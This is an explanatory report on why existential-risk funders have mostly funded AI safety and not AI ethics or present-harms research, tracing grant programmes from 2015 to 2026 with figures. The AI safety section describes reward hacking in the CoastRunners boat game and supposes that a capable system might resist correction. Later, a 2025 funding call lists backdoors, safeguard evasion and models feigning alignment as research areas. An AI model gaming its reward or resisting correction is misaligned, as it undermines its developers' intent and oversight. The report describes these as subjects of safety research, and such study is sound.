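# Why existential-risk funders have rarely paid for AI ethics and present-harms research

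## Who funds work on catastrophic AI risk, and what is research on present-day harms?

Charitable money for research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from two largely separate groups of donors. Existential-risk funders choose AI grants mainly by how much they lower the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Most of their AI money goes to AI safety, the research community that studies how to keep increasingly capable systems from causing severe accidents, aiding severe misuse or escaping human control. Present-harms research covers damage that AI systems do now, such as when hiring software marks down women, a welfare agency's program wrongly accuses claimants of fraud, cameras track a minority, or badly paid workers label violent images. Much of it comes from AI ethics, a research community centred on two annual conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability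 and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Existential-risk funders have paid for a large share of independent AI safety research but little research on present harms.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, of San Francisco, is by far the largest existential-risk funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and for most of its history Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff" for the foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Coefficient Giving now also advises other donors,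 who gave more than $100 million through it in 2024. It reported over twice as much for 2025 by mid-November (Coefficient Giving, 2025). But Moskovitz and Tuna had supplied most of the $7 billion it had given away, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. The organisation picks causes that it judges important, neglected and tractable, and its staff then look for grants within each cause. In AI they usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest of donors. One grantmaker investigates a proposal, and a typical grant then needs active sign-off from only one other person, according to the head of the AI programme in Coefficient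 Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. Coefficient Giving then formally recommends the grant to a funding partner, usually Good Ventures, which can decline. The grants pay for work such as tests of whether a model could help a hacker or a maker of pathogens, methods for containing models that try to get round their safeguards, policy research on AI chips, and courses and fellowships for people entering the field, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion to such work in 2026.

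Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund describes itself as a "virtual fund", according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, meaning that it collects applications and organises the judging, while the donor makes the grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* sets out its method, the S-Process (the S stands for simulation). Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part in 2025. A recommender draws a marginal utility function for each applicant, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant already has. A recommender might rate the first $100,000 for a small group very highly and the fifth $100,000 at almost nothing. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how far he defers to each. Software calculates the grants from all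 these curves, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

The recommenders sat on three panels, a main one and two smaller ones on freedom and fairness. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, got $548,000: $192,000 on the main panel's recommendation, $265,000 on the freedom panel's, $15,000 on the fairness panel's and $76,000 from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. Support from one panel can be enough for an applicant to get funding. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, got its whole $200,000 on the freedom panel's recommendation. Recommendations in the round totalled $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86 per cent.

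Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, soon after it started. Most of its present wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who donated cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. The institute chooses many of its grantees through requests for proposals, in which it names a topic and invites bids. It also makes grants directly to organisations, and its *2025 Grants* lists some of them.

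The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller and much easier for a newcomer to approach. It pooled gifts from many donors under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026. The average grant was about $42,000. Its managers mostly did other work, such as safety research or running organisations, and chose grants part-time. The fund deliberately relied on their judgement, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), in which they announced its closure that August. Its formal remit covered anything that might improve the long-run future, but in its last years it mostly funded work on AI risk. A successor with full-time staff, the Transformative AI Fund, opened the day the closure was announced. Lundin,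 who runs it, expects projects outside catastrophic risk to make up a small minority of its grants.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Several of these funders have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, an otherwise critical account, explains that the movement's classic recommendation is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets at a very low cost per life saved. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists start from the claim that future people matter and could vastly outnumber people alive today. If a trillion people might live in the future,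 then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, and by that arithmetic very small reductions in risk can outweigh large benefits now. A person can hold either view without the other. Many effective altruists give only to global health or animal welfare, and someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years can fear a catastrophe purely for the sake of people already alive.

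### AI ethics

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She is Black, and she suspected the problem was widespread. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested the idea in *Gender Shades* (2018), which they presented at the first of the conferences now called FAccT.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test. Roughly 80 to 86 per cent of the people in two standard collections of face photographs had lighter skin, so a product could score well on those collections and still fail badly on people with darker skin. The researchers gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by sex and by skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. They then ran the photographs through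 three commercial products that guess a person's sex from the face.

| Product | Errors, all faces | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Two of the three products misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, although the overall figures looked respectable. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2019, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

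*Gender Shades* is an algorithmic audit, a structured test of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated standards. Plenty of work in AI ethics does not measure error rates. A more accurate face analyser is also a better surveillance tool, and many in the field would first ask who wants it, who profits from it and whether the people it is used to watch had any say.

Campos and Schiff trace the field to older traditions in computing ethics, engineering ethics and robot ethics. Worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms gave these traditions new urgency in the 2000s and 2010s. Universities and public research agencies fund much of the work, as do foundations with a record in civil rights and social justice and, less comfortably, technology companies. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to jointly fund a fairness research programme.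 Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (she says Google fired her; the company said it had accepted her resignation). A year later she opened an independent institute, DAIR, with money from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

### AI safety

In December 2016, OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The program learned by reinforcement, trying random moves at first and coming to favour those that earned reward. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over repeatedly. The boat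 caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

Researchers call this reward hacking. A burning boat in a game does no harm, but a more capable system is better at finding gaps between the target its makers wrote down and the result they wanted, and a system with real responsibilities could do serious damage through such a gap. It might also have reason to resist correction if correction would reduce its reward. Closing the gap is part of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what people value, though these aims can differ. Ajeya Cotra, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, warned in a post listed in Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that a perfectly aligned system would respect its designers' intent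 and could still be bad for the world.

The field began outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute turned in 2005 to the danger such a system might pose. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute. Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024) reports that the university closed it in April 2024 after 19 years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two institutes' ideas to a wide audience. Academic computer scientists took more notice after 2016, when Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats reward hacking as an ordinary research problem.

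Private donors have funded work on catastrophic AI risk from the start, and AI companies now pay for much of it in-house. Governments began funding it later, through safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that independent groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger is not a neutral source, but his organisation did give Redwood a single grant of $36 million in November 2025. Donors and AI companies have also had close ties. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and served as a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Jaan Tallinn*, and Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million.

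### Where the two fields meet

The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is loose. Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, calls the two terms "fuzzy around the edges" and separates them roughly by time, with ethics covering the effects of present AI and safety covering the transformative consequences of future AI. Campos and Schiff list concerns shared by people in both communities, including privacy, manipulation, misinformation and independent auditing. Some funding is also hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute has supported "Unmasking AI", a project on ethical risks and relations between large technology companies and governments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

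The face analysers and the racing boat failed in similar ways. IBM's product got nearly nine faces in ten right and the boat outscored human players, but each failed at something else people wanted from it. The causes differ, and *Gender Shades* focuses on whom the failure harms, a question the boat example doesn't raise. But both fields study AI that does what people do not want, and a donor worried about that could reasonably have backed both, though few have. A researcher who studies reward hacking can seek funding from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn or the Transformative AI Fund, while one who audits face analysis mostly turns to public research agencies, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, or the companies that sell the software.

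## Did the first AI-risk grant programmes pay for law, ethics and fairness?

The first open grant competition for AI safety funded work on law, economics and several kinds of ethics, but no research on discrimination. The Future of Life Institute ran it in 2015, when the funders were unsure which research would turn out to matter. Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit of facial-analysis software three years later.

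### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. Elon Musk gave his $10 million because of their agreement, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute then invited proposals for a first round of grants worth about $6 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for a total of $105 million, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Expert reviewers narrowed the field in two stages, and on 1 July the institute's president, Tegmark, announced 37 winners in *And the winners are…* (2015).

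Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had followed the competition closely. Its staff concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, so they added $1,186,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

The Future of Life Institute announced a total of about $7 million, but its page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The 37 awards itemised in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

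The call for proposals included sample questions on law and ethics. They covered who should be liable when an autonomous system does damage, whether to ban some autonomous weapons, how a driverless car should weigh a small risk of injury against a near-certain repair bill, and how far privacy can survive as AI gets better at reading surveillance footage. None was about discrimination. Applicants could work on near-term problems if the solutions were "likely to be important first steps toward long-term solutions", but the institute gave priority to research that would still be useful for far more capable AI. It also wanted to fund work that ordinary science funders would pass over, and warned that a good candidate for the US National Science Foundation would generally not be a good candidate for this programme.

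### Where the money went

The awards fall into seven groups by the content of their published summaries.

| Type of project | Awards | Money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 18 | $3,061,883 | 46% |
| Law, policy and professional ethics | 4 | $1,921,974 | 29% |
| Machine ethics | 5 | $745,000 | 11% |
| Economics | 3 | $345,318 | 5% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
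| Training for students | 2 | $199,807 | 3% |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2% |

Some of these classifications are arguable. David Parkes of Harvard, for example, borrowed his theory from economics but used it to design rules for AI systems that interact, so his $200,000 award counts here as technical. Most of the large sum for law and policy is a single $1.5 million award for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre under Nick Bostrom. The other three awards in that group total $421,974, or 6 per cent of the programme.

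The institute had expected to spend roughly 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, not counting policy, education and conferences. By its own categories, it spent 21 per cent. But the call for proposals listed machine ethics under "law and ethics", and more than half of that money went to machine ethics.

### The projects outside computer science

Bostrom's centre was to develop AI policies for governments and industry leaders. Its proposal focused on the long term, when AI systems would exceed human abilities in most domains. According to the proposal, policy for such systems had to come before the technology, unlike policy for nuclear fission, which had come afterwards.

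Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study liability. Liability is hard to assign when a program's makers could not predict what it would do and the program is not itself a legal person. Asaro planned to distinguish the causal, legal and moral senses in which such a program might count as an agent, survey current liability law, and write a book with recommendations for policymakers. The project concerned future systems, but it would also matter to someone hurt by an existing one, such as a delivery robot.

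Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York. He argued in his proposal that researchers in different disciplines were working on parts of the same problem without knowing of one another, so they missed gaps and duplicated each other's work. Twenty-five people came to the first workshop, in April 2016, including representatives of the engineers' association IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. The organisers invited mostly scientists to the second workshop, and some social theorists, legal scholars, philosophers and ethicists.

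Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study autonomous weapons. Her team's proposal described the relationship between AI and weapons as "a pressing issue now". Several governments had adopted "meaningful human control" as a test of whether such weapons are acceptable, but had not settled what it meant. Roff's team set out to define it. They also planned a public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, to find out which functions were already automated and how people kept control of them. Their partner, the British disarmament group Article 36, described the work in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*.

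Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study how taxes and subsidies should change over time to best handle the transition to a fully automated economy. Technological progress depends on human effort, and taxing effort generally reduces it. But as automation advances, a government may need to redistribute more income to people whose skills no longer earn a living. In the extreme case, most people are out of work and a productive minority supports everyone, so each advance raises the taxes that discourage further progress.

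The other two economics awards dealt with more immediate issues. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study trading programs, which already dominated the markets for many financial assets. His team would simulate markets full of such programs, search for weaknesses traders could exploit, and trace how a sudden mispricing might spread into a wider panic. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work.

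### What "ethics" meant

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral judgement into machines. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University received $200,000 for work on this. The team observed that most AI systems judge an action only by its consequences, whereas people also consider rights, promises, motives and family roles. It planned to identify such factors using moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning. It would then weigh conflicting factors using game theory and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

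Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua received $275,000 to study groups in which people and machines decide together. She proposed to write basic ethical laws as constraints on what a system may do, rank further principles by priority and context, and cap the risk of breaking the basic laws when the outcome is uncertain. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $200,000 to help planning programs avoid harmful side effects. These programs look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A $20,000 award paid for research on whether AI can learn moral concepts as people do, and a $50,000 award paid for research on AI agents that police other AI agents.

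Researchers at FAccT mostly use "AI ethics" to mean something different from this work. A bank's lending program might turn down reliable borrowers from one part of town while following every moral rule its designers gave it, because the fault lies in the records it learned from. An auditor would want to know how often this happens, to whom, and who has to put it right. Research in machine ethics might one day produce a program that takes the answers into account, but it does not involve investigating those questions.

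Michael Wooldridge's award at Oxford came closer to addressing fairness. It provided $125,000 towards a code of ethics for AI researchers to follow, modelled on medical codes and covering medicine, driverless vehicles and automated trading. A code for medical AI could well have dealt with unequal treatment of patients, but the published summary does not mention it.

No project among the 37 proposed to measure or correct discrimination by a deployed system. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne named credit risk as an example, but his project concerned people who feed false data to a learning system rather than the people it scores. The Future of Life Institute lists 43 publications from the grants. None has discrimination or fairness in its title, though two are about differential privacy, a way to learn from personal data without exposing any one individual.

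This is weak evidence that anybody meant to keep fairness out. Few researchers worked on it in 2015, and the call did not ask for it. Open Philanthropy does not publish the rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot know whether any of the roughly 260 losing teams proposed such a project. The awards to Roff and Wellman show that reviewers did not reject work merely because it dealt with existing technology. Asaro and another grantee, Manuela Veloso, who was funded to make robots explain their decisions, also took part in a July 2016 White House workshop at New York University on AI's near-term social and economic effects.

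### Why Open Philanthropy welcomed breadth

Open Philanthropy explained its top-up by saying that AI safety research was at such an early stage that it would be "premature to have confident expectations" about which directions would prove important once AI became dangerous. It therefore hoped to bring in experts from many backgrounds, and it was pleased that the proposals differed so much from one another and from earlier work. It favoured, "with low confidence", work on systems whose reasoning people can check, systems that cope with unfamiliar conditions, systems that accurately estimate their own uncertainty, and forecasting.

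A longer paper from the same year, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists law, ethics, economics and policy among the kinds of research a donor could support. It also gives a second reason for breadth, which is that much research on long-term problems might overlap with short-term ones such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment, and so could do some good even if it never affected the long term. That is close to an argument for funding present-harms research, though it treats the present benefit as a bonus. The paper adds that Open Philanthropy had not looked closely at social issues such as job losses.

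Open Philanthropy had one worry that did favour the technical projects, which was that attention to the field might lead to bad regulation. It thought the risks were too poorly understood for anyone to campaign for regulation yet. On balance, it guessed that more research would make bad regulation less likely, but it singled out technical research, in contrast to social science, policy, law and ethics, as particularly unlikely to lead to more regulation.

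Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for the broader projects did not last. A year and a half into the grants, it reviewed their results. It judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine more promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It thought it probably would not have wanted to fund the six policy and strategy projects directly. The review was brief and Open Philanthropy stressed that it had little confidence in these judgements, but they suggest a preference for technical work. So does a separate grant of $100,000 to the institute, which Open Philanthropy made mainly to help it run a call for "technical research". Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had already explained in 2016 why it was concentrating on catastrophic risks.

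According to the review, Open Philanthropy had also grown more concerned about applicants who described their existing research as AI safety and then carried on as before. A broad call makes this easy, and a funder can guard against it by asking applicants for a closer connection to the problem.

### The 2018 round

The Future of Life Institute restricted its second grant competition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outperform people at all cognitive tasks. The *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) required applicants to address such systems directly or explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making them safe and beneficial.

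The institute said it made the change because the problems that general AI would bring were neglected. Many new research groups and funders had entered the field since 2015, but many of them dealt with immediate or fairly short-term issues, and few resources went to the problems of general AI. On this reasoning, a donor should leave the short-term issues to others, however serious they are. This argument holds only if others are funding those issues, but in its call the institute grouped them together and gave no funding figures for discrimination, surveillance or any other present harm.

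The range of eligible subjects stayed wide. The institute expected to spend about 70 per cent on computer science and related technical fields and about 30 per cent on everything else, including economics, law, ethics, sociology and policy. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten awards and their amounts, which came close to that split. Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI, then at Yale, received $276,000. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model which rewards and penalties would get competing developers to keep a safety agreement. A guide to economists' utility functions received $78,289. Together, these three projects took 29 per cent of the money.

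But the problems they addressed had changed. None of the ten projects was about trading programs, weapons or jobs. Dafoe's proposal cited a survey in which the median AI researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told Conn that the round was "more narrowly focused" than the first.

Ethics again meant teaching machines morality. Peter Stone of the University of Texas received $200,000 for a system in which people work alongside AI agents and give them negative feedback when they do something morally bad. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* calls what the agents are meant to develop an "inner-conscience". The word "fair" appeared in one title, Josh Tenenbaum's *Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation*, which received $150,000. The project studied how people coordinate with unfamiliar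 partners and how a machine might learn to do the same.

### The 2025 calls

Seven years later Open Philanthropy ran two calls of its own. It planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on the larger one, which was for technical safety and was about six times the size of the whole 2015 programme. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* presented the call as preparation for AI systems that might be misaligned. Open Philanthropy had thought it too early to pick directions in 2015, but this call covered 21 research areas. The ones Open Philanthropy advertised included ways round a model's safeguards, hidden backdoors, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

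The other call was for AI governance, and the six areas Open Philanthropy named still included law, along with policy development, the policies of leading AI companies and international governance. Neither ethics nor economics had its own area. Independent applicants and people in universities, nonprofits and companies could apply. Exceptional proposals on other subjects could still succeed, in Coefficient Giving's words, "as long as they are relevant to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI". In the same year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a separate panel for fairness.

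Between 2015 and 2025, these programmes stayed open to lawyers and policy researchers but set increasingly strict requirements for their topics. In 2015 a study of present technology could win funding as a first step towards long-term solutions, and reviewers were generous about what counted. By 2018 it had to be a necessary step towards safe general AI, and by 2025 Open Philanthropy's governance call required a link to catastrophe. Fairness had never been part of these programmes. Asaro's study of liability would clearly have fitted the 2025 governance call. Webb's work on taxes and Vardi's meeting on jobs would have needed a new argument connecting them to catastrophic risk, as would an audit of a hiring program.

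## Why do these funders say they leave present harms to others?

Existential-risk funders often argue that discrimination, surveillance and job losses matter, but that other donors already pay for work on them, so an extra dollar does more good when spent on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set out this reasoning in 2016, when few donors gave anything to reduce catastrophic AI risk. By 2026, donors were on course to give AI safety more than $1.5 billion in a year, while a coalition of ten large foundations had pledged about $100 million a year for a much wider set of AI's effects on society. The argument that other donors already cover present harms has therefore become weak. The case for leaving those harms out now depends mostly on how likely the funders think a catastrophe is and how much they think their grants can do about it.

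### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets. Tractability is how much of the problem extra money and work would solve.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first donors in a field can pay for its best researchers and most promising projects, and later donors choose from what is left. The recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund apply the same reasoning to individual applicants, drawing curves that show the value of each additional dollar falling as the grant grows.

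Suppose the benefit B of work on a problem grows with the logarithm of yearly spending F, so that B = k ln F, where k is a constant for that problem. Every doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, about 0.69k, whether it takes the field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The next dollar is worth k/F, which halves each time spending doubles. The constant k is larger when a solution would be worth more (importance) and when a given percentage increase in spending would bring it closer (tractability).

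If two problems have the same k, but one gets $500 million a year and the other $50 million, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the less-funded problem. A $10 million grant would raise spending there by 20 per cent and add 0.182k, while on the better-funded problem it would raise spending by 2 per cent and add 0.020k. But if k is 30 times larger for the better-funded problem because far more lives depend on it, the same grant does about three times as much good there. A donor can therefore agree that a problem is neglected and still have good reason not to fund it.

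The logarithm is a convenient approximation. It gives the first dollar in an empty field infinite value, but in practice there may be nobody to hire. Holden Karnofsky ran into this problem when he considered AI risk for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He found few grants that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and he expected the cause to take a lot of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

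F should also include money that others will spend later. If a government is about to fund a line of research, a donor who funds it first may only save the government some money.

### Karnofsky's reasons in 2016

In a post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky rated the risks of advanced AI as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He attributed most of the importance to transformative AI, his term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought it had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He also wrote that the risks he had in mind did not apply to the AI systems of the day.

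He was most concerned about misuse, such as a dictator or terrorist gaining an enormously powerful technology, and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He then turned to harm that might come simply from wide use of AI. Automation could leave many people with worse jobs or none, and could greatly increase inequality. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to work on this, and he gave three reasons:

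- The effects would probably develop gradually, so society would have chances to respond.
- The damage would be less extreme, and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
- The problem was "somewhat less neglected" than misuse and accidents.

Karnofsky added that the ranking "could easily change" as his organisation learned more and came across new opportunities.

Karnofsky supported the claim that catastrophic risk was neglected with a survey of the field. A few organisations worked on it, most of them connected to effective altruism, and he believed some could use much more money. The only large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who had since turned his attention and much of his funding to OpenAI. Karnofsky still thought the case left "plenty of room for doubt", because AI companies and academics might cover every useful angle themselves. He did not similarly survey spending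 on jobs or inequality, so readers had to trust his comparison.

The post does not mention bias or discrimination, but it does mention surveillance and policing as areas that AI could change greatly even if it never became transformative. Karnofsky thought the programme might help with such problems as a side benefit, and suggested that the misuse of surveillance and drones might give policy researchers a starting point for thinking about worse misuse later. Using his three reasons to explain why Open Philanthropy did not fund fairness research means extending them to a subject he did not discuss.

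The point about extremity applies easily to present harms, since a biased lending program can ruin many people's plans without threatening human survival. The point about gradual change is less convincing. A bank can switch thousands of applicants to a new scoring program in a day, and those it turns down may never learn why. Society can respond only if somebody measures what the program does, as present-harms researchers do.

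The argument that present harms were less neglected is the weakest of these reasons, at least for 2016. Economists had studied automation and unemployment for decades, but few researchers worked on fairness in machine learning, and the conference now called FAccT had not yet met. Fairness research might therefore have looked like good value for funders by Karnofsky's own criterion.

### What staff have said since

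Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar account in 2019 in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. He said the organisation made all its choices based on importance, tractability and neglectedness. It had judged AI very important and mostly neglected by other funders, but it had been, and remained, much less certain that it could make a difference. Open Philanthropy accepted this uncertainty because of its policy of "hits-based giving", under which most grants may fail so long as a few succeed on a large scale.

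Muehlhauser also expected governments to neglect the problem because politicians think in election cycles and so have little incentive to prepare for the long-term effects of AI. Effective altruists often argue that present harms such as bias and misinformation, by contrast, attract money without their help because these harms are visible and immediate.

Open Philanthropy applied the same test outside AI. When the reporter asked why it had not made climate change one of its first global priorities, a spokesman said that climate change was a major issue but that other problems had looked more neglected and tractable.

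By then the organisation had given more than $110 million to AI risk, half of it in a $55 million grant for a new centre at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on security and technology. Inside Philanthropy said this might make it the largest funder of AI oversight. That seems to count against the idea that present harms had richer funders, though it compares individual funders, not whole fields. The article also cites a Chronicle of Philanthropy count of $583 million in AI-related donations since 2015. That total does not settle the question either, because it includes gifts to build up university AI departments as well as funding for a Harvard and MIT centre that studied AI in criminal justice.

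In October 2025 Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety remained underfunded for the size of the risk. It compared AI safety with climate change, which received roughly $9–15 billion in philanthropy in 2023, about 20 times Coefficient Giving's estimate for AI safety in 2024. It did not compare AI safety with AI ethics. That comparison would test Karnofsky's third reason, though an organisation that wants to recruit new donors to AI safety has no particular reason to make it.

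In 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI programme still used the old vocabulary. The funder says it concentrates on the "most important and neglected" problems that transformative AI raises, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals to save its effort for its biggest bets.

### How much money each side gets

Nobody publishes a complete account of spending on either side. The available figures mix grants already made with forecasts and promises.

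| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million in 2025 | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Forecast |
| All funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | About $550 million in 2025 | Best guesses |
| All funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* | About $1.8 billion in 2026 | Forecast |
| Humanity AI, ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Pledged |
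| Humanity AI, first pooled grants | $8 million in 2026 | Awarded |
| Humanity AI, open call | $10 million in 2026 | Offered |
| ReDDDoT, a US government programme with private partners | Over $18 million in 2025 | Awarded |

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and forecasts about six times that for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That year it also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three.

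The totals from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are less exact. Its compiler warns that some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The $350 million forecast for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, was made by doubling its figure for the first half of 2026. The 2026 total also includes $250 million that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give through a programme that also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without the foundation, the total is still about $1.5 billion.

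The largest pledge on the other side is $500 million from Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Mellon and Mozilla, launched in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas of work: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Spread evenly over five years, the pledge comes to $100 million a year. But the total combines a common pool with grants that each foundation makes itself, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the money the foundations would have spent on AI anyway.

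Much of the money will also go to things other than present-harms research. The coalition's aims include protecting artists' copyright and improving AI in schools, for example. Fairness is not one of the five areas, though the foundations mention automated decisions about credit under "security".

The first grants from the common pool came in 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten awards of $500,000 each. The recipients include the AI Now Institute, which studies how to hold AI companies and governments accountable, and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR. Another $3 million will help communities have a say in how AI is built and used, starting with events in libraries. The coalition set aside the remaining $10 million for an open call. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened the call to community-led projects on education, work and the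 arts, but left out democracy and security, the two areas closest to most research on surveillance and discrimination.

Some of the foundations' own grants are larger. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that MacArthur began with $10 million, of which $2 million went to AI Now. Even so, Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is larger than a year of the whole coalition's pledge.

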